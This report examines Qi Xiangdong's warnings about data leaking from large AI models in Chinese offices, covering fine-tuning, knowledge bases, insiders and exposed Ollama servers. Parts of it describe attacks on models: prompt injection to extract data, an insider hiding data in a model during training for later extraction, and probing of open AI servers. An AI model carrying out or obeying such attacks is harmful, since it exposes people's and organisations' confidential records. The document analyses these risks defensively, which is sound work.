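# Qi Xiangdong on data leaks from generative AI in government and industry

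## Qi Xiangdong and the spread of large models in Chinese offices

Qi Xiangdong (born 1964) is a Chinese cybersecurity entrepreneur who chairs Qi An Xin Technology Group, a Beijing company that protects the networks of government bodies and large firms. He is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body whose members submit policy proposals. Since early 2025 he has warned that Chinese institutions are installing large AI models carelessly, and that state, business and personal data can leak as a result. These models, which include the ones behind chatbots, are trained on huge amounts of text and produce text and other output.

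Qi was responding to the spread of R1, a model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 rivalled the best American models, and anyone could download and run it for free. Within weeks, local governments, banks, hospitals and state-owned companies were announcing that they had installed it or connected to it.

Qi comes from Inner Mongolia and took his first degree at a college of posts and telecommunications in Changchun, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025). He co-founded the internet security company Qihoo 360, where he became chief executive in 2005, and founded Qi An Xin in 2014. By March 2025 he had served three years on the CPPCC's National Committee. He told China Daily that before making a suggestion there, he always visits the people it concerns, and that government departments had responded well to some of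 his ideas. He is also a vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official association of private business. He and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, both attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025.

### What Qi An Xin sells

Qi An Xin's products include firewalls, intrusion detection, software that manages office computers, and tools that extract evidence from seized phones. The February 2025 issue of its in-house magazine, 奇安信 (2025; the title is the company's Chinese name), lists a sale worth more than 12 million yuan to a national power grid company, a contract of around 10 million yuan with a large commercial bank, and twelve forensic products that won places on a Ministry of Public Security purchasing scheme. The March issue, 奇安信 (2025), describes a state telecommunications operator with Qi An Xin's software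 on nearly 400,000 devices.

The company also breaks into its clients' networks, at their request, to find the weak points. In one such exercise, which 奇安信 has described, the attack team could not break through a financial firm's outer defences, so it answered a job advertisement. The team befriended the recruiter on a messaging app and sent a "CV" that contained malicious code, which the recruiter opened. The attackers used that computer to reach a marketing website with a flaw in its upload function, then a file of shared passwords, and finally the server that controlled 10,447 office machines. Qi's people know from practice how an organisation loses control of its data, and they often exploit ordinary weaknesses such as a reused password, a missing software update or a trusting employee.

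Qi and his company also sell protection against the risks he warns about. In March 2025 Qi was already promoting a "security red zone" for large models, a set of protections around the model, its data and the devices that access it. In June 2026 the company launched five security products within a week. That September it presented a package with Huawei's Ascend chip business for government and company clients that run AI on their own premises. 紫牛新闻's *奇安信联合华为昇腾发布智能体安全联合解决方案* (2026) reported that the company had shrunk its security model, QAX-GPT, from 32 billion to 7 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) so that clients could run it on modest hardware. By the company's measure, the smaller version kept 98.43% of the original's performance at judging threats. The company's own figures about the danger need an outside check because of this commercial interest, though the interest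 doesn't make Qi's warning false.

### How a large model handles data

An organisation's data can enter a large model system in several ways, and the way in largely decides how it can get out again.

A developer first trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. The model can sometimes reproduce passages from the documents it was trained on, although it does not keep them as files. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on an organisation's own data, such as a court's past rulings or a bank's correspondence with customers. It leaves traces of that data in the parameters, and nobody can delete them as they would a file. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, calls this a secret that many companies do not understand. In NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT may share user inputs, security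 experts say*, he warns that sensitive information used to build a helpdesk model, for example, can reappear in its output.

A prompt is the text or file that a user gives the model. Answering a prompt does not change the model's parameters, but the prompt does reach the server that runs the model, whose operator may store it, read it or use it in later training.

Most offices that want answers about their own affairs add a knowledge base, a store of documents that the system searches for each question. The system gives the model the passages that seem relevant, along with the prompt. A new document can therefore shape answers the same day, with no new training. Qi uses "small data" to mean the compact, cleaned, high-value records that an organisation prepares for its model. The output may contain material from any of these sources, and the reader may have no right to see the original.

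If a clerk in a district office pastes a citizen's complaint into a public chatbot to get a summary, the citizen's name, address and grievance go to the outside company that runs the chatbot. What happens to them then depends on the provider's terms. Writing in 奇安信, the legal researcher Zhu Yuan compared two privacy policies from late 2024. DeepSeek's policy covered collecting users' text, images and files and storing them on servers in mainland China. OpenAI's allowed the company to train its models on users' content unless they opted out, and to store data in the United States, Ireland and elsewhere. The place of storage matters a good deal in law for a Chinese government office, but with either service the office has sent a copy of the letter to an outside company.

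With an in-house model, which the office runs on servers it controls, the letter can stay where it was. Chinese sources call this "private" or "local" deployment. Keeping data private is a main reason for it, according to the April 2025 issue of the company magazine, 奇安信 (2025). The office then takes over work that the provider used to do. It has to decide who may access the server and which documents the model may search for each user, and it has to detect unauthorized connections.

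### The rush after DeepSeek

Chinese officials had experimented with large models on a smaller scale before 2025. A state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), counted at least 56 suppliers whose products were used in government, mainly for telephone hotlines, automated customer service, city management, health and education. Even so, CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) placed the country in an "initial exploratory stage".

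Because DeepSeek had published R1's parameters, an organisation no longer needed to develop a model or pay for access to one. DeepSeek's own website was often too crowded to use, so people turned to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which quickly set up a model on a user's own machine. Tencent's *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks!* (2026) recounts how R1 spread this way into company networks and onto personal computers, and reports that Tencent's security researchers found vulnerabilities to be common in these programs.

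Qi An Xin was among the early adopters. On 5 February 2025, sixteen days after R1's release, it announced that it had connected its products to DeepSeek and used R1 to improve its own security model. By the end of that month, according to 奇安信, more than 20 of the large companies owned by the central government had connected to DeepSeek, along with governments, financial institutions and hospitals across the country. Also in February, the province of Hunan banned hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions. By late April, several cities had built AI into their public service platforms and internal work. The South China Morning Post reported, in an article that also ran as The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China’s DeepSeek craze*, that some district governments were drafting and proofreading documents with DeepSeek's models and had linked AI to surveillance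 cameras to help find lost people. Unpublished official drafts and camera footage of citizens are both sensitive data.

Li Jianping, the magazine's editor-in-chief, wrote in the February issue of 奇安信 that institutions were hurrying because connecting to a large model had become a measure of whether they were carrying out the national "AI+" policy, which promotes AI in every industry. Officials under that pressure gain from an early announcement and get little credit for a slow security review. Li's colleagues wrote in the same issue that the usual checks before launch, from the origin of the software to the safety of its connections, existed almost in name only. They cited a scan in which 88.9% of the active servers running Ollama were open to anyone on the internet. Qi himself used milder language than his staff.

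### What Qi has said since 2024

The phrase most closely tied to Qi's campaign, "AI + security", appeared in a proposal to China's annual political sessions in March 2024. 奇安信 summarises that year's proposals without naming who made them, so the summary's only link between this one and Qi is the slogan, which he used constantly a year later. The proposal was for joint research into AI tools for cyber defence, policies to bring such products into every industry, and more specialists. The summary describes AI as a tool for the security industry and does not mention leaks from the models.

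DeepSeek led Qi to focus on the models themselves, though he welcomed it warmly. At a technology conference in Wuhan on 6 February 2025, he predicted that entrepreneurs, and no longer only the giants, would lead innovation in AI. He added that data privacy, infrastructure security and the manipulation of people's beliefs needed attention. On 26 February, in Global Times' *DeepSeek shakes West’s dominance over AI devt, triggering explosion of large models* (2025), he likened DeepSeek's decision to publish its model to a "starting pistol" for the industry. In the same interview, he made his best-known charge, that most government and enterprise institutions were "rather casual" about deploying large models and that the risks to their networks and data were "beyond imagination".

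He repeated the charge on 4 March, during the CPPCC's annual session. In Global Times' *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (2025), it covers "most institutions" and adds that they are unaware of the risks. Neither interview gives a number, cites a survey or names a careless institution. The closest thing to a basis is a statement in 奇安信 by Qi An Xin's staff that they had studied several thousand customers. That is a large group, and the staff's view of it is probably well informed. But because these organisations all deal with a security company, and the magazine does not explain how the staff judged them, "most" is best read as an experienced vendor's impression.

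Qi explained the risks more clearly during March. In an interview that 奇安信 reprinted, he described dangers inside the models, attacks by criminals using AI, and attacks on AI systems that run public services. Two of these can cause data leaks. Wrong settings and weak passwords can expose a model's database, and an attack on a model inside a city's or a government's systems can release private records. He told Ouyang (2025), in *AI advance prompting security safeguards*, that a successful attack of that kind could also halt services and production. His proposed remedies included compulsory security rules for large models and a special fund for "AI + security" products.

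At the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou on 29 April 2025, Qi argued that as models improve, people will rely on them for decisions, and a hacker who corrupts the data can then steer those decisions. Staff can do similar damage by accidentally putting wrong information into a knowledge base. These concerns are more about what goes into a model than what leaks out of it, although The Star also reports that he called for closer monitoring of the core data that models use and for alerts on abnormal access. In June he told the Beijing Cybersecurity Conference that "traditional data protection fails against AI-powered attacks", in the words of Science and Technology Daily (2025).

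A year later his language was more commercial. At the same conference on 2 June 2026, he said that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, were creating a new demand for data security. GMT8 Press' *Qi Anxin's Qi Xiangdong* (2026), which mistakenly calls him chairman of Qihoo 360, reported that he described the moment as a strategic window that government and business organisations had to seize. ITBear科技资讯's *齐向东谈AI时代网络安全* (2026) reported his view that attackers now have a natural advantage, because AI has automated their work while most defences remain static and manual. At the product launch of 22 June he pointed to two new models from the American company Anthropic that hackers, he said, had broken through within 72 hours of release. *告别“哪里漏补哪”* by 王 and 晓风 (2026) reported his conclusion that institutions should stop patching flaws one by one and build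 defences that hold while flaws remain.

On 3 July 2026 Qi told the state news agency Xinhua that security was the "bottom line" of a digital society and that cities needed control over data at every stage of its use. He also named all five of the new products. In the interview, *专访齐向东* (展 and 胡, 2026), he described his customers differently than he had sixteen months earlier. He now said that organisations in every industry want to use AI but do not dare to, because AI-driven attacks and the flaws of AI itself have increased their fears. Caution may have spread since the earlier account, or the careless and the fearful may always have been different organisations. His advice was the same in either case, because both kinds need better security.

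## How an organisation's own model can leak its data

Qi's most distinctive argument about leaks is that organisations have to take the security of small data very seriously. He made it on 10 April 2025 in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, at the launch of a national competition for new uses of data. In an interview there, he said that "data" usually means big data, a huge mass of fragmented records of uneven quality from which it is hard to extract much value. To build a specialised model, such as one for government services, an organisation labels and cleans these records and condenses them into small data. Qi argued that the data becomes much more important because the organisation then feeds its model on this concentrated set. In the account in 奇安信, he called the security of small data the key to introducing government models in a steady and orderly way.

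Chinese policy encourages this concentration. At the same launch, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, asked for high-quality datasets in industry, medicine and finance to be built faster, according to the administration's *2025年“数据要素×”大赛正式启动* (2025). A year later the government drafted a plan for more and better datasets to train industry-specific models. It released the final version on 8 June 2026, according to *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If concentrated data is dangerous, the danger has probably grown since Qi described it.

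### Ten years of data on one drive

Qi said that concentrated data matters more. His colleague Zhang Yong, Qi An Xin's vice-president in charge of research and development, told 奇安信 that when a company gathers its core data in one place, a thief could take everything valuable it has accumulated in ten years by copying it once onto a USB stick. A month earlier, the editor of 奇安信 had pointed out that a company cannot get its secrets back once they have been taken.

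Qi An Xin holds several hundred petabytes of security data (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and Zhang Yong said that it stores the important parts separately and under strict authorisation. Zhang Zhuo, another vice-president, described in the same issue how staff sorted and labelled this private data into a training set of several hundred billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. A token is usually a few bytes of text, so the set would take up roughly one to four terabytes. A portable drive can hold that much, but not hundreds of petabytes. An ordinary government office has much less text, and its training set might well fit on Zhang Yong's USB stick.

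This concern may be slightly overstated. Staff can remove names and account numbers while cleaning the data, so a leak of the compact set would do less harm to the people in it than a leak of the raw records. One store is also easier to guard than fifty. Concentrating the data raises the loss from a successful theft, but whether it makes theft more likely depends on who can access the data.

### Insiders and outsourced staff

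Qi had spoken about access on 27 March, two weeks before the interview in Xiong'an, when he told a data-security seminar in Wuhan that organisations in the age of large models needed to pay more attention to small data, disloyal insiders and the management of outsourced work. Earlier that month, he had told Global Times that defences for large models must prevent "internal sabotage and external attacks". In Wuhan he also predicted that these concerns would bring a boom in data security and spread two technologies his company sells: zero trust, which checks every user and device at each request, and secure workspaces, which let staff handle data without taking it out.

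Zhang Yong and Li Hongliang, who runs Qi An Xin's network security department, explained in 奇安信 how the three concerns connect. They drew on the company's experience installing models in its own offices.

Before the models came, Zhang said, the company's files and expertise were scattered across the business and served at most one department, such as product development. A specialised model needs this kind of knowledge, which he considers more decisive than chips or computing power, so staff gathered it for training. An old report on a forgotten server is fairly safe partly because few people know it exists, and the search for training material removes that protection.

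Somebody then has to prepare the data. Data labelling in the broad sense includes screening, cleaning, classifying, annotating and checking, according to a 2025 report from CAICT, and people may have to open the records at any of these stages. Li listed the new jobs as algorithm engineers, data engineers, data managers, labellers, and the staff who deploy, test and release the model. Algorithm engineers once had no reason to look at security data, but now consult it constantly to see whether the training is working. Labellers may be contractors or interns who soon leave, yet they handle records that only certain employees could previously see. The old rules, which matched each class of data to the people who needed it, did not cover these jobs.

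Once the model is ready, employees of every rank and region put questions to the same system. Zhang called this the most profound change of all, because it has almost flattened the old system of permissions. The model may draw on data from many departments, and nobody can easily specify in advance what sensitive material an answer will contain.

Zhang's account assumes that an organisation had a sound permission system for the model to flatten, but the law firm Han Kun (2025) found in its work with Chinese companies that many had never had one. Some believed that more access was always better and gave employees, and even outsourced workers, more than their jobs required. They did not review permissions regularly or cancel them promptly when somebody left or changed posts, and at some firms staff could copy and download sensitive information fairly freely. Han Kun was describing data security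 in general, not AI, but its findings suggest that a large model often makes an old weakness worse, and that an organisation with careless permissions is at greater risk from one than Qi An Xin was.

Outsourced workers have also leaked secrets without AI being involved. On 28 March 2025, the day after Qi's speech, the Ministry of State Security published the case of a cleaner who had stolen and photographed material at an organisation that handles state secrets. The cleaner worked for a property-management contractor, and the organisation had not supervised how the contractor handled secrecy. 奇安信 reported that the cleaner passed three state secrets and six other pieces of intelligence to a foreign spy agency. A labeller may not even have to steal such documents, since they may be provided as part of the job.

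The June 2024 issue of 奇安信 named labelling, the movement of data and the training process as new sources of risk. In January 2025 four government departments called for rules on detecting and monitoring security risks in labelling, and for clear responsibility at every step, according to Qi An Xin (2025). A national standard followed in April. The draft in CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* takes a broad view of safety that includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, so preventing leaks is only part of its purpose. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), which several government agencies issued jointly in May, covers the protection of data that trains and runs AI systems. It emphasises accurate results, which depend on nobody tampering with the data.

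### The agency that trained on secrets

奇安信 magazine describes an unnamed government agency that installed a model for government work. To meet the needs of its work, the agency then used sensitive and even classified data to train and fine-tune a specialised version. After that, it could no longer see where the data was going or control the risk. It eventually bought Qi An Xin's protection for large models.

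The case comes from the vendor, in an article that promotes the product, and includes no date, place or other detail that an outsider could check. The vendor describes an agency that lost track of its secrets, which is a serious problem, but does not report a leak.

The agency's decision looks odd because it seems to have chosen an approach that Zhang Zhuo, one of Qi An Xin's own model-builders, considered the wrong fit. Writing elsewhere in the same issue, he said that an organisation sometimes cannot put knowledge into a model through training, and that this is common when the material is classified. He thought that letting the model look up documents suited such cases better, although he found that this method handled context-dependent meaning poorly.

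### What comes out in the answers

A model can also leak data in ordinary use, even if no one copies the training set, breaks into an unprotected server or pastes a document into a public chatbot. How the data leaks depends on whether it is in the model's parameters or its knowledge base.

A fine-tuned model is more likely to repeat its training data when it overfits, meaning that it learns the particular examples too closely instead of the general pattern behind them. Zhang Zhuo warned that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters on a small dataset easily causes overfitting. He was worried about the loss of general ability, not about leaks, but a model may overfit in the same way on a small set of valuable records. The argument made by Qi and his colleagues shows that leaks are possible, but they did not measure how often fine-tuned models reveal real records. The rate probably varies a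 great deal with how often a record appears in the dataset and how many times the model is trained on that dataset.

An office can restrict who may open a file, but it cannot set the same permissions on a fact that training has spread across a model's billions of parameters. The model therefore cannot reliably give the director a full answer and the intern a partial one. The office can instead limit who uses the whole model, filter its answers, or train separate models for separate groups.

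A knowledge base can preserve existing limits on who can read each document because the documents remain separate files. The system can check who is asking and search only the files that person may read. But somebody has to build this check, and the underlying permissions have to be correct. Software Analyst Cyber Research, a firm that studies the security industry, wrote in an article in 奇安信 that excessive access was the main problem for companies with AI assistants. Its example was Microsoft's Copilot, which can gather large amounts of a company's data through Microsoft 365. If the permissions on a salary list let any employee open it, an assistant can reveal its contents in answer to a simple question, even to employees who would not have known where to find it.

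In January 2025, customers of Sage, a British maker of business software, found that its AI accounting assistant, Sage Copilot, was including other customers' data, such as invoices, in its replies. Sage confirmed the fault, suspended the assistant and later restored it, according to Qi An Xin's summary of a report by the technology news site The Register. The summary does not give the technical cause. The case is only partly comparable to a leak from an in-house model, because the data leaked between Sage's customers rather than between departments of one organisation. It does show that an assistant can disclose confidential records even when nobody appears to have attacked it. Software Analyst Cyber Research also briefly mentions that the South Korean government fined a start-up about $93,000 for leaking sensitive customer data in chats.

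Attackers can also provoke leaks. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that makes the model disregard its operator's instructions. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on large models and disclosure of sensitive information second. Zhang Yong said that Qi An Xin's experience bore this out. He described an outsider who gets a model to release more than its operator allows, and an insider who hides sensitive data in a model during training to extract it later. Qi's worry about disloyal staff is most specific to AI in the second case, because an ordinary search for copied files might miss the hidden data. In a March 2026 interview with China Electronics News (2026), Qi was still asking for stronger control over both permissions and content.

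### One personnel file, from archive to answer

Suppose a city's water bureau wants an AI assistant to answer employees' questions about leave. The bureau's archive contains the file of a deputy section chief who took 120 days off after an operation and later received a disciplinary warning. Three people in the personnel office can open the file.

A data engineer exports the whole archive to a training server. A contractor's employee reads each file and tags its contents, marking the deputy's file as containing an approved long medical leave and a disciplinary matter. The bureau's team turns the tagged files into sample questions and answers, and sets some aside for testing. Copies of the deputy's medical history are now in the archive, the export, the labelling software, the training set and perhaps the test set and a backup. A dozen people can read it without breaking any rule. A thief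 who copies the labelled files gets every employee's record, already sorted, with the sensitive parts marked.

The team removes the names from its sample questions and answers, fine-tunes the model on them and opens it to 2,000 employees. One of them asks whether anybody has had more than ninety days of sick leave. The model replies that a deputy section chief in pipe maintenance had 120 days after surgery. The answer contains no name, but everybody in pipe maintenance knows who it is. On another day the model might give only the general rule, or blend several people's cases into one that never happened. Because the answers vary in this way, the leak is hard to find in testing, and a reader can't be sure that a leaked detail is true.

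If the bureau had used a knowledge base, the system would have searched for the file when the question arrived. It would have skipped the file if it had a working permissions check; otherwise, the model could have quoted the file word for word, including the name. When the personnel office eventually destroys the record, it can remove the file from a knowledge base the same day, but the fine-tuned model may retain what it learned until the bureau replaces it with one trained without the file.

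### How often insiders are to blame

Qi's emphasis on insiders fits poorly with his company's own figures. Qi An Xin (奇安信) published an analysis of 201 major data-security incidents at governments and companies worldwide that became public in 2024. External threats caused 71.8% of them, while insider leaks accounted for 6.4%, operating errors for 6.9% and leaks by business partners for 2.1%. The last three categories together make up only about 15%. The percentages match a total of 188 incidents rather than 201, so the company seems to have left 13 out of the breakdown. On that basis, there were about 135 incidents with external causes and 12 insider leaks.

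The count covers data security in general, so it cannot show how labellers or model engineers behave. It also depends on which incidents become public. Of the 201 incidents, 92 were extortion attacks, and in 55 of those the criminals simply stole data and threatened to publish or sell it. Such criminals have an interest in publicity. An employer who catches a contractor with copied files may prefer to settle the matter quietly, and an employer who never notices the copying cannot report it. The true share of insider leaks is therefore probably higher than 6.4%, though these figures are not enough to estimate how much higher.

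The access that Qi worries about also matters in many external attacks. Qi An Xin's analysts listed weak passwords, late software updates, poor classification of data and insecure suppliers among the internal weaknesses behind leaks. If a hacker takes over the computer of a labeller who can read the entire training set, the hacker can take all of it. Qi's case for narrowing access is stronger than his emphasis on disloyal staff, because narrower access limits the damage whether the thief is an insider or an outsider.

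## Whether public chatbots or in-house servers expose more data

An organisation can control its own model tightly and still lose data when an employee pastes a document into an external one. On one view, this is the main danger, and organisations should run their own models to avoid it. Qi's 2025 warnings support a different view, that a badly installed in-house model can expose the data the organisation wanted to keep internal.

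The usual example of careless pasting comes from Samsung Electronics in 2023. Two programmers gave ChatGPT source code to check and optimise, and a third employee gave it a recording of an internal meeting to turn into a presentation. CPO Magazine's *Samsung Employees Fed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT* reported that such cases had led some companies to consider building internal chatbots. Samsung banned programs like ChatGPT at work, and *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) quoted a memo in which the company threatened to dismiss offenders.

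China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warned in its 2024 framework for AI safety that staff of government agencies and companies may leak work secrets and business secrets by entering internal data into a model. PromptRiskDB's *Cyberspace risks (Risks of information leakage due to improper usage)* reproduces the warning. Qi does not appear to have spoken publicly about staff pasting data into chatbots, but in February 2025 the research centre at his company, Qi An Xin, listed the Samsung leak in the company's magazine among security problems that AI has brought.

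People who know the risk sometimes still upload sensitive files to public chatbots. In the summer of 2025, the interim head of a major American cybersecurity agency uploaded contracting documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT, according to CyberHoot's *Cybersecurity Leader Uploads Sensitive Files to AI* (2026).

### What happens to a pasted document

The provider may keep the document it receives, the model's answer and details of who sent it. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* lists responses, account details and device information among the data that DeepSeek stores. DeepSeek also asked for a phone number at registration, which allowed it to link a pasted letter to a particular person. Its users could set conversations to disappear after 7 to 30 days, while OpenAI's users had to delete old conversations one by one, according to the comparison of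 privacy policies in Qi An Xin's magazine. Either way, an office has no practical way to check that every copy has been deleted.

If the provider trains a later model on a pasted letter, the chance that the model repeats part of it to a stranger is probably small, because one letter is a tiny part of the training set. The risk is larger for text that many employees paste repeatedly, such as a standard contract or widely used code.

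A provider can also leave its records open to outsiders, as DeepSeek did in January 2025. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz looked at about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, most of which seemed harmless. They then checked less common ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and found two that led to a database with no password. One of its tables held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys that programs use to log in.

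The researchers had found the database within minutes, and anyone else who found it could have taken full control of it. An intruder might also have copied passwords and files from the server, depending on the database's settings. Wiz did not try this, for ethical reasons. It told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake, but it described the steps in detail and DeepSeek acted on its report. The finding is good evidence that a leading provider left users' chats unprotected. It is weaker evidence of how much anyone lost, because only some of the million log lines contained chats and Wiz did not report that anyone else had copied them.

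Staff may also give a document to the wrong company. Qi An Xin's XLab laboratory counted 2,650 internet domains imitating DeepSeek between 1 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. Criminals used some of these to steal passwords or trick visitors into installing malware.

Relay services, which pass a user's prompts to a foreign model, add another company that handles the data. Chinese developers use them because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that some relay platforms kept users' data without adequate encryption, so it could leak or be sold. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) also reported the ministry's warning that some operators secretly substitute cheaper models for the ones their customers pay for.

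### How often staff send sensitive data

The best available figures come from Harmonic Security, which sells tools that keep company data out of AI services. It sampled one million prompts and 20,000 files that employees sent to 300 AI tools between April and June 2025. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reported that 43,700 of the prompts (4.4%) and 4,400 of the files (22%) contained sensitive information. The rate may be higher for files simply because they are longer, since a single account number could be enough to classify a fifty-page document as sensitive.

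At that rate, if 500 office workers each sent ten prompts a day, about 220 of the 5,000 prompts would contain something sensitive. Over 250 working days, that would be about 55,000 sensitive prompts. If the staff also uploaded 100 files a day, about 22 would be sensitive.

These numbers depend heavily on the sample. Harmonic drew it from organisations that had already installed its tools, and Axios noted that exposure elsewhere could be higher. These customers may have stricter rules than most, but they may also have bought the tools because their staff use AI a great deal. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reports that Harmonic had earlier analysed tens of thousands of prompts from 2024 and found sensitive information in 8.5%. At that rate, the office in the example would send 425 sensitive prompts a day.

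Most of the sensitive material in the 2024 sample was about customers and employees, but in 2025 the most common type was computer code. The fall from 8.5% to 4.4% may therefore reflect changes in who the users were or how the material was classified, and is poor evidence that staff became more careful. A Chinese district office handles many citizens' letters and little code, so its rate could be well above or below either figure.

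Harmonic also counted what staff sent, not what outsiders obtained. About a quarter of the sensitive prompts went through the free version of ChatGPT and another 15% through free versions of Google's Gemini. The rest went through other tools or paid accounts, and an employer may have contracts with some of those providers that limit what they do with the data. A lawyer who enters client details under such a contract takes a smaller risk than one who uses a personal account.

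A ban on chatbots would also miss some of the data that employees send to AI models. Employees put legal strategy, internal emails and client data into programs such as Grammarly and Canva, which have AI built in. Company systems often did not recognise these programs as AI tools, according to Axios.

### The scan of Ollama servers

In-house models can also expose data. In February 2025, Qi An Xin's internet-mapping platform detected 8,971 servers running the program Ollama, of which 6,449 were active. The company found that 88.9% of the active servers, about 5,730, let anyone use them without logging in. It warned that strangers could steal computing power, obtain data, interrupt the service or delete the model. Some people had already used automated scripts to find open DeepSeek servers and take over so much of their capacity that a number of them crashed.

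In the opening editorial of the same issue of the magazine, Li Jianping applied the 88.9% figure to all privately deployed large models, but the article inside gives it only for active Ollama servers. The figure also does not mean that nearly 90% of DeepSeek servers are open, because Ollama runs many other models and DeepSeek's models also run on other software.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. Somebody has to change one setting before other computers can reach it over a network. Even then, a firewall can block connections from outside the organisation, so an outside scanner will get no answer.

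Qi An Xin's scan counted exposed Ollama servers, but it can't show what share of organisations leave their servers open, because Qi An Xin had no count of the servers hidden behind firewalls. Suppose 1,000 organisations run Ollama and 900 of them keep it behind a firewall. If a scan finds the other 100 and 89 have no login, then 89% of the servers it found are open, but only 8.9% of all the servers are.

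Other scans confirm that open servers are common. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 on the internet, many of them at companies that rent out computing power. SentinelOne and Censys later recorded 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries during a joint 293-day study. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. This total includes every machine the researchers saw during that period, 36% of them only once, so it can't be compared with Qi An Xin's count to measure growth.

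Many of the machines probably have nothing to do with a government office or a company's confidential files. Such a scan counts a model left open on a student's home computer the same as one at a ministry. By one classification, 56% of the machines were on telecom networks, which include home internet connections. By another, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. The researchers could not classify between 16% and 19% of the machines.

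### What a stranger can get from an open server

An open model with nothing attached to it exposes little more than computing power. If the organisation has fine-tuned it or connected it to a knowledge base, a stranger may be able to obtain internal data just by asking. SentinelOne gives the example of an attacker who asks the model to summarise the project roadmap.

SentinelOne found that 48% of the servers advertised the ability to use other software, for instance to run code or read files. Some also had the combination of models that a knowledge base typically needs. The researchers inferred this from the servers' settings. Neither SentinelOne nor Qi An Xin reported how many servers held confidential documents, which is the number that matters most for data leaks.

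Attackers are looking for open AI servers, so an administrator can't count on one staying unnoticed. Decoy AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, attackers tried to make AI servers connect to machines the attackers controlled. In another, they sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 addresses to learn which models were answering. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes this as reconnaissance for later attacks.

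Installing the software can introduce a weakness. Attackers could use the flaws Tencent found in programs such as Ollama to steal data or take control of a user's device. On 29 January 2025, Qi An Xin found two malicious software packages, "deepseeek" and "DeepSeekai", in a public library for programmers. Their code was written to collect system settings, which often include secret keys, and send them to an outside address. The packages could not complete the attack as configured, and the company suspected their maker was still testing them.

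A model behind a firewall can also be exposed. In a test for a large company, Qi An Xin's attackers used a previously unknown flaw to enter an internet-facing system. From there they found the administrators' login gateway and broke into it with another unknown flaw. They then took over the software that manages the company's servers and reached the model. An internet scan would not have found the model, but intruders with the same access could have read any sensitive data stored with it. This was a single exercise by skilled attackers who had two unknown flaws to use, so it shows that such a breach is possible but gives little idea of how often one happens.

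The Chinese security company NSFOCUS, a rival of Qi An Xin, also concluded in 2025 that private deployment was increasing the risk of leaks. NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* cites five major breaches involving large models in January and February of that year, which exposed chat histories, keys and passwords. The two companies' agreement is limited evidence, since both sell protection for such systems.

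### Why the percentages cannot settle it

Qi An Xin's 88.9% is a share of servers and Harmonic's 4.4% is a share of prompts, so the two figures don't show that in-house models are twenty times as dangerous as public chatbots. Every sensitive prompt in Harmonic's sample went to an outside service, though perhaps nobody there read it. Strangers could have got into the open servers, though perhaps none did, or there was nothing worth taking. Neither company attempted a fair comparison, which would follow similar offices for a year, some with public chatbots and some with in-house models, and count the sensitive records that reached people with no right to see them.

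The likely size of a loss differs too. An employee who pastes a letter into a chatbot discloses only that letter, while an open in-house server may expose a whole archive, especially if the organisation has prepared what Qi calls small data for its model. A public provider's mistake can expose even more in total, because its database holds prompts from many organisations, but each organisation loses only what its own staff typed.

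The in-house weakness found in Qi An Xin's scan is much easier to fix. One administrator can restore Ollama's default setting or put a login in front of it, whereas stopping 220 sensitive prompts a day means changing the habits of 500 people. An in-house model is therefore probably safer for sensitive work if the organisation has competent administrators. An office with nobody to maintain the server may be safer with a provider whose contract restricts the use of the office's data, or with a system run by a higher level of government. The official guidance in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* favours the government-run system.

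### Domestic models and in-house models

Chinese companies often treat the choice as one between foreign and domestic models. Jiang Wenxi of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and his colleagues studied more than 28,000 exchanges between listed Chinese companies and their investors from January 2022 to June 2025. Companies whose annual reports used many data-related terms tended to avoid foreign AI and prefer domestic models. They used foreign models mostly for low-risk work such as translation and customer service. CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference* attributes this to fear of leaks and of breaking China's rules on sending data abroad, and reports that cost was not the obstacle.

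Companies' statements to investors may not match what their employees do. The companies also had a reason to stress domestic models, because share prices rose when companies announced they were adopting AI, but stayed flat or did worse when the AI was foreign. Still, the companies with the most sensitive data had good legal reasons to prefer domestic models.

Using a domestic model does not necessarily mean running it in-house. A company that moves from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's public chatbot may stop its data from leaving China, but it still depends on an outside provider's security, and the open database that Wiz found belonged to DeepSeek.

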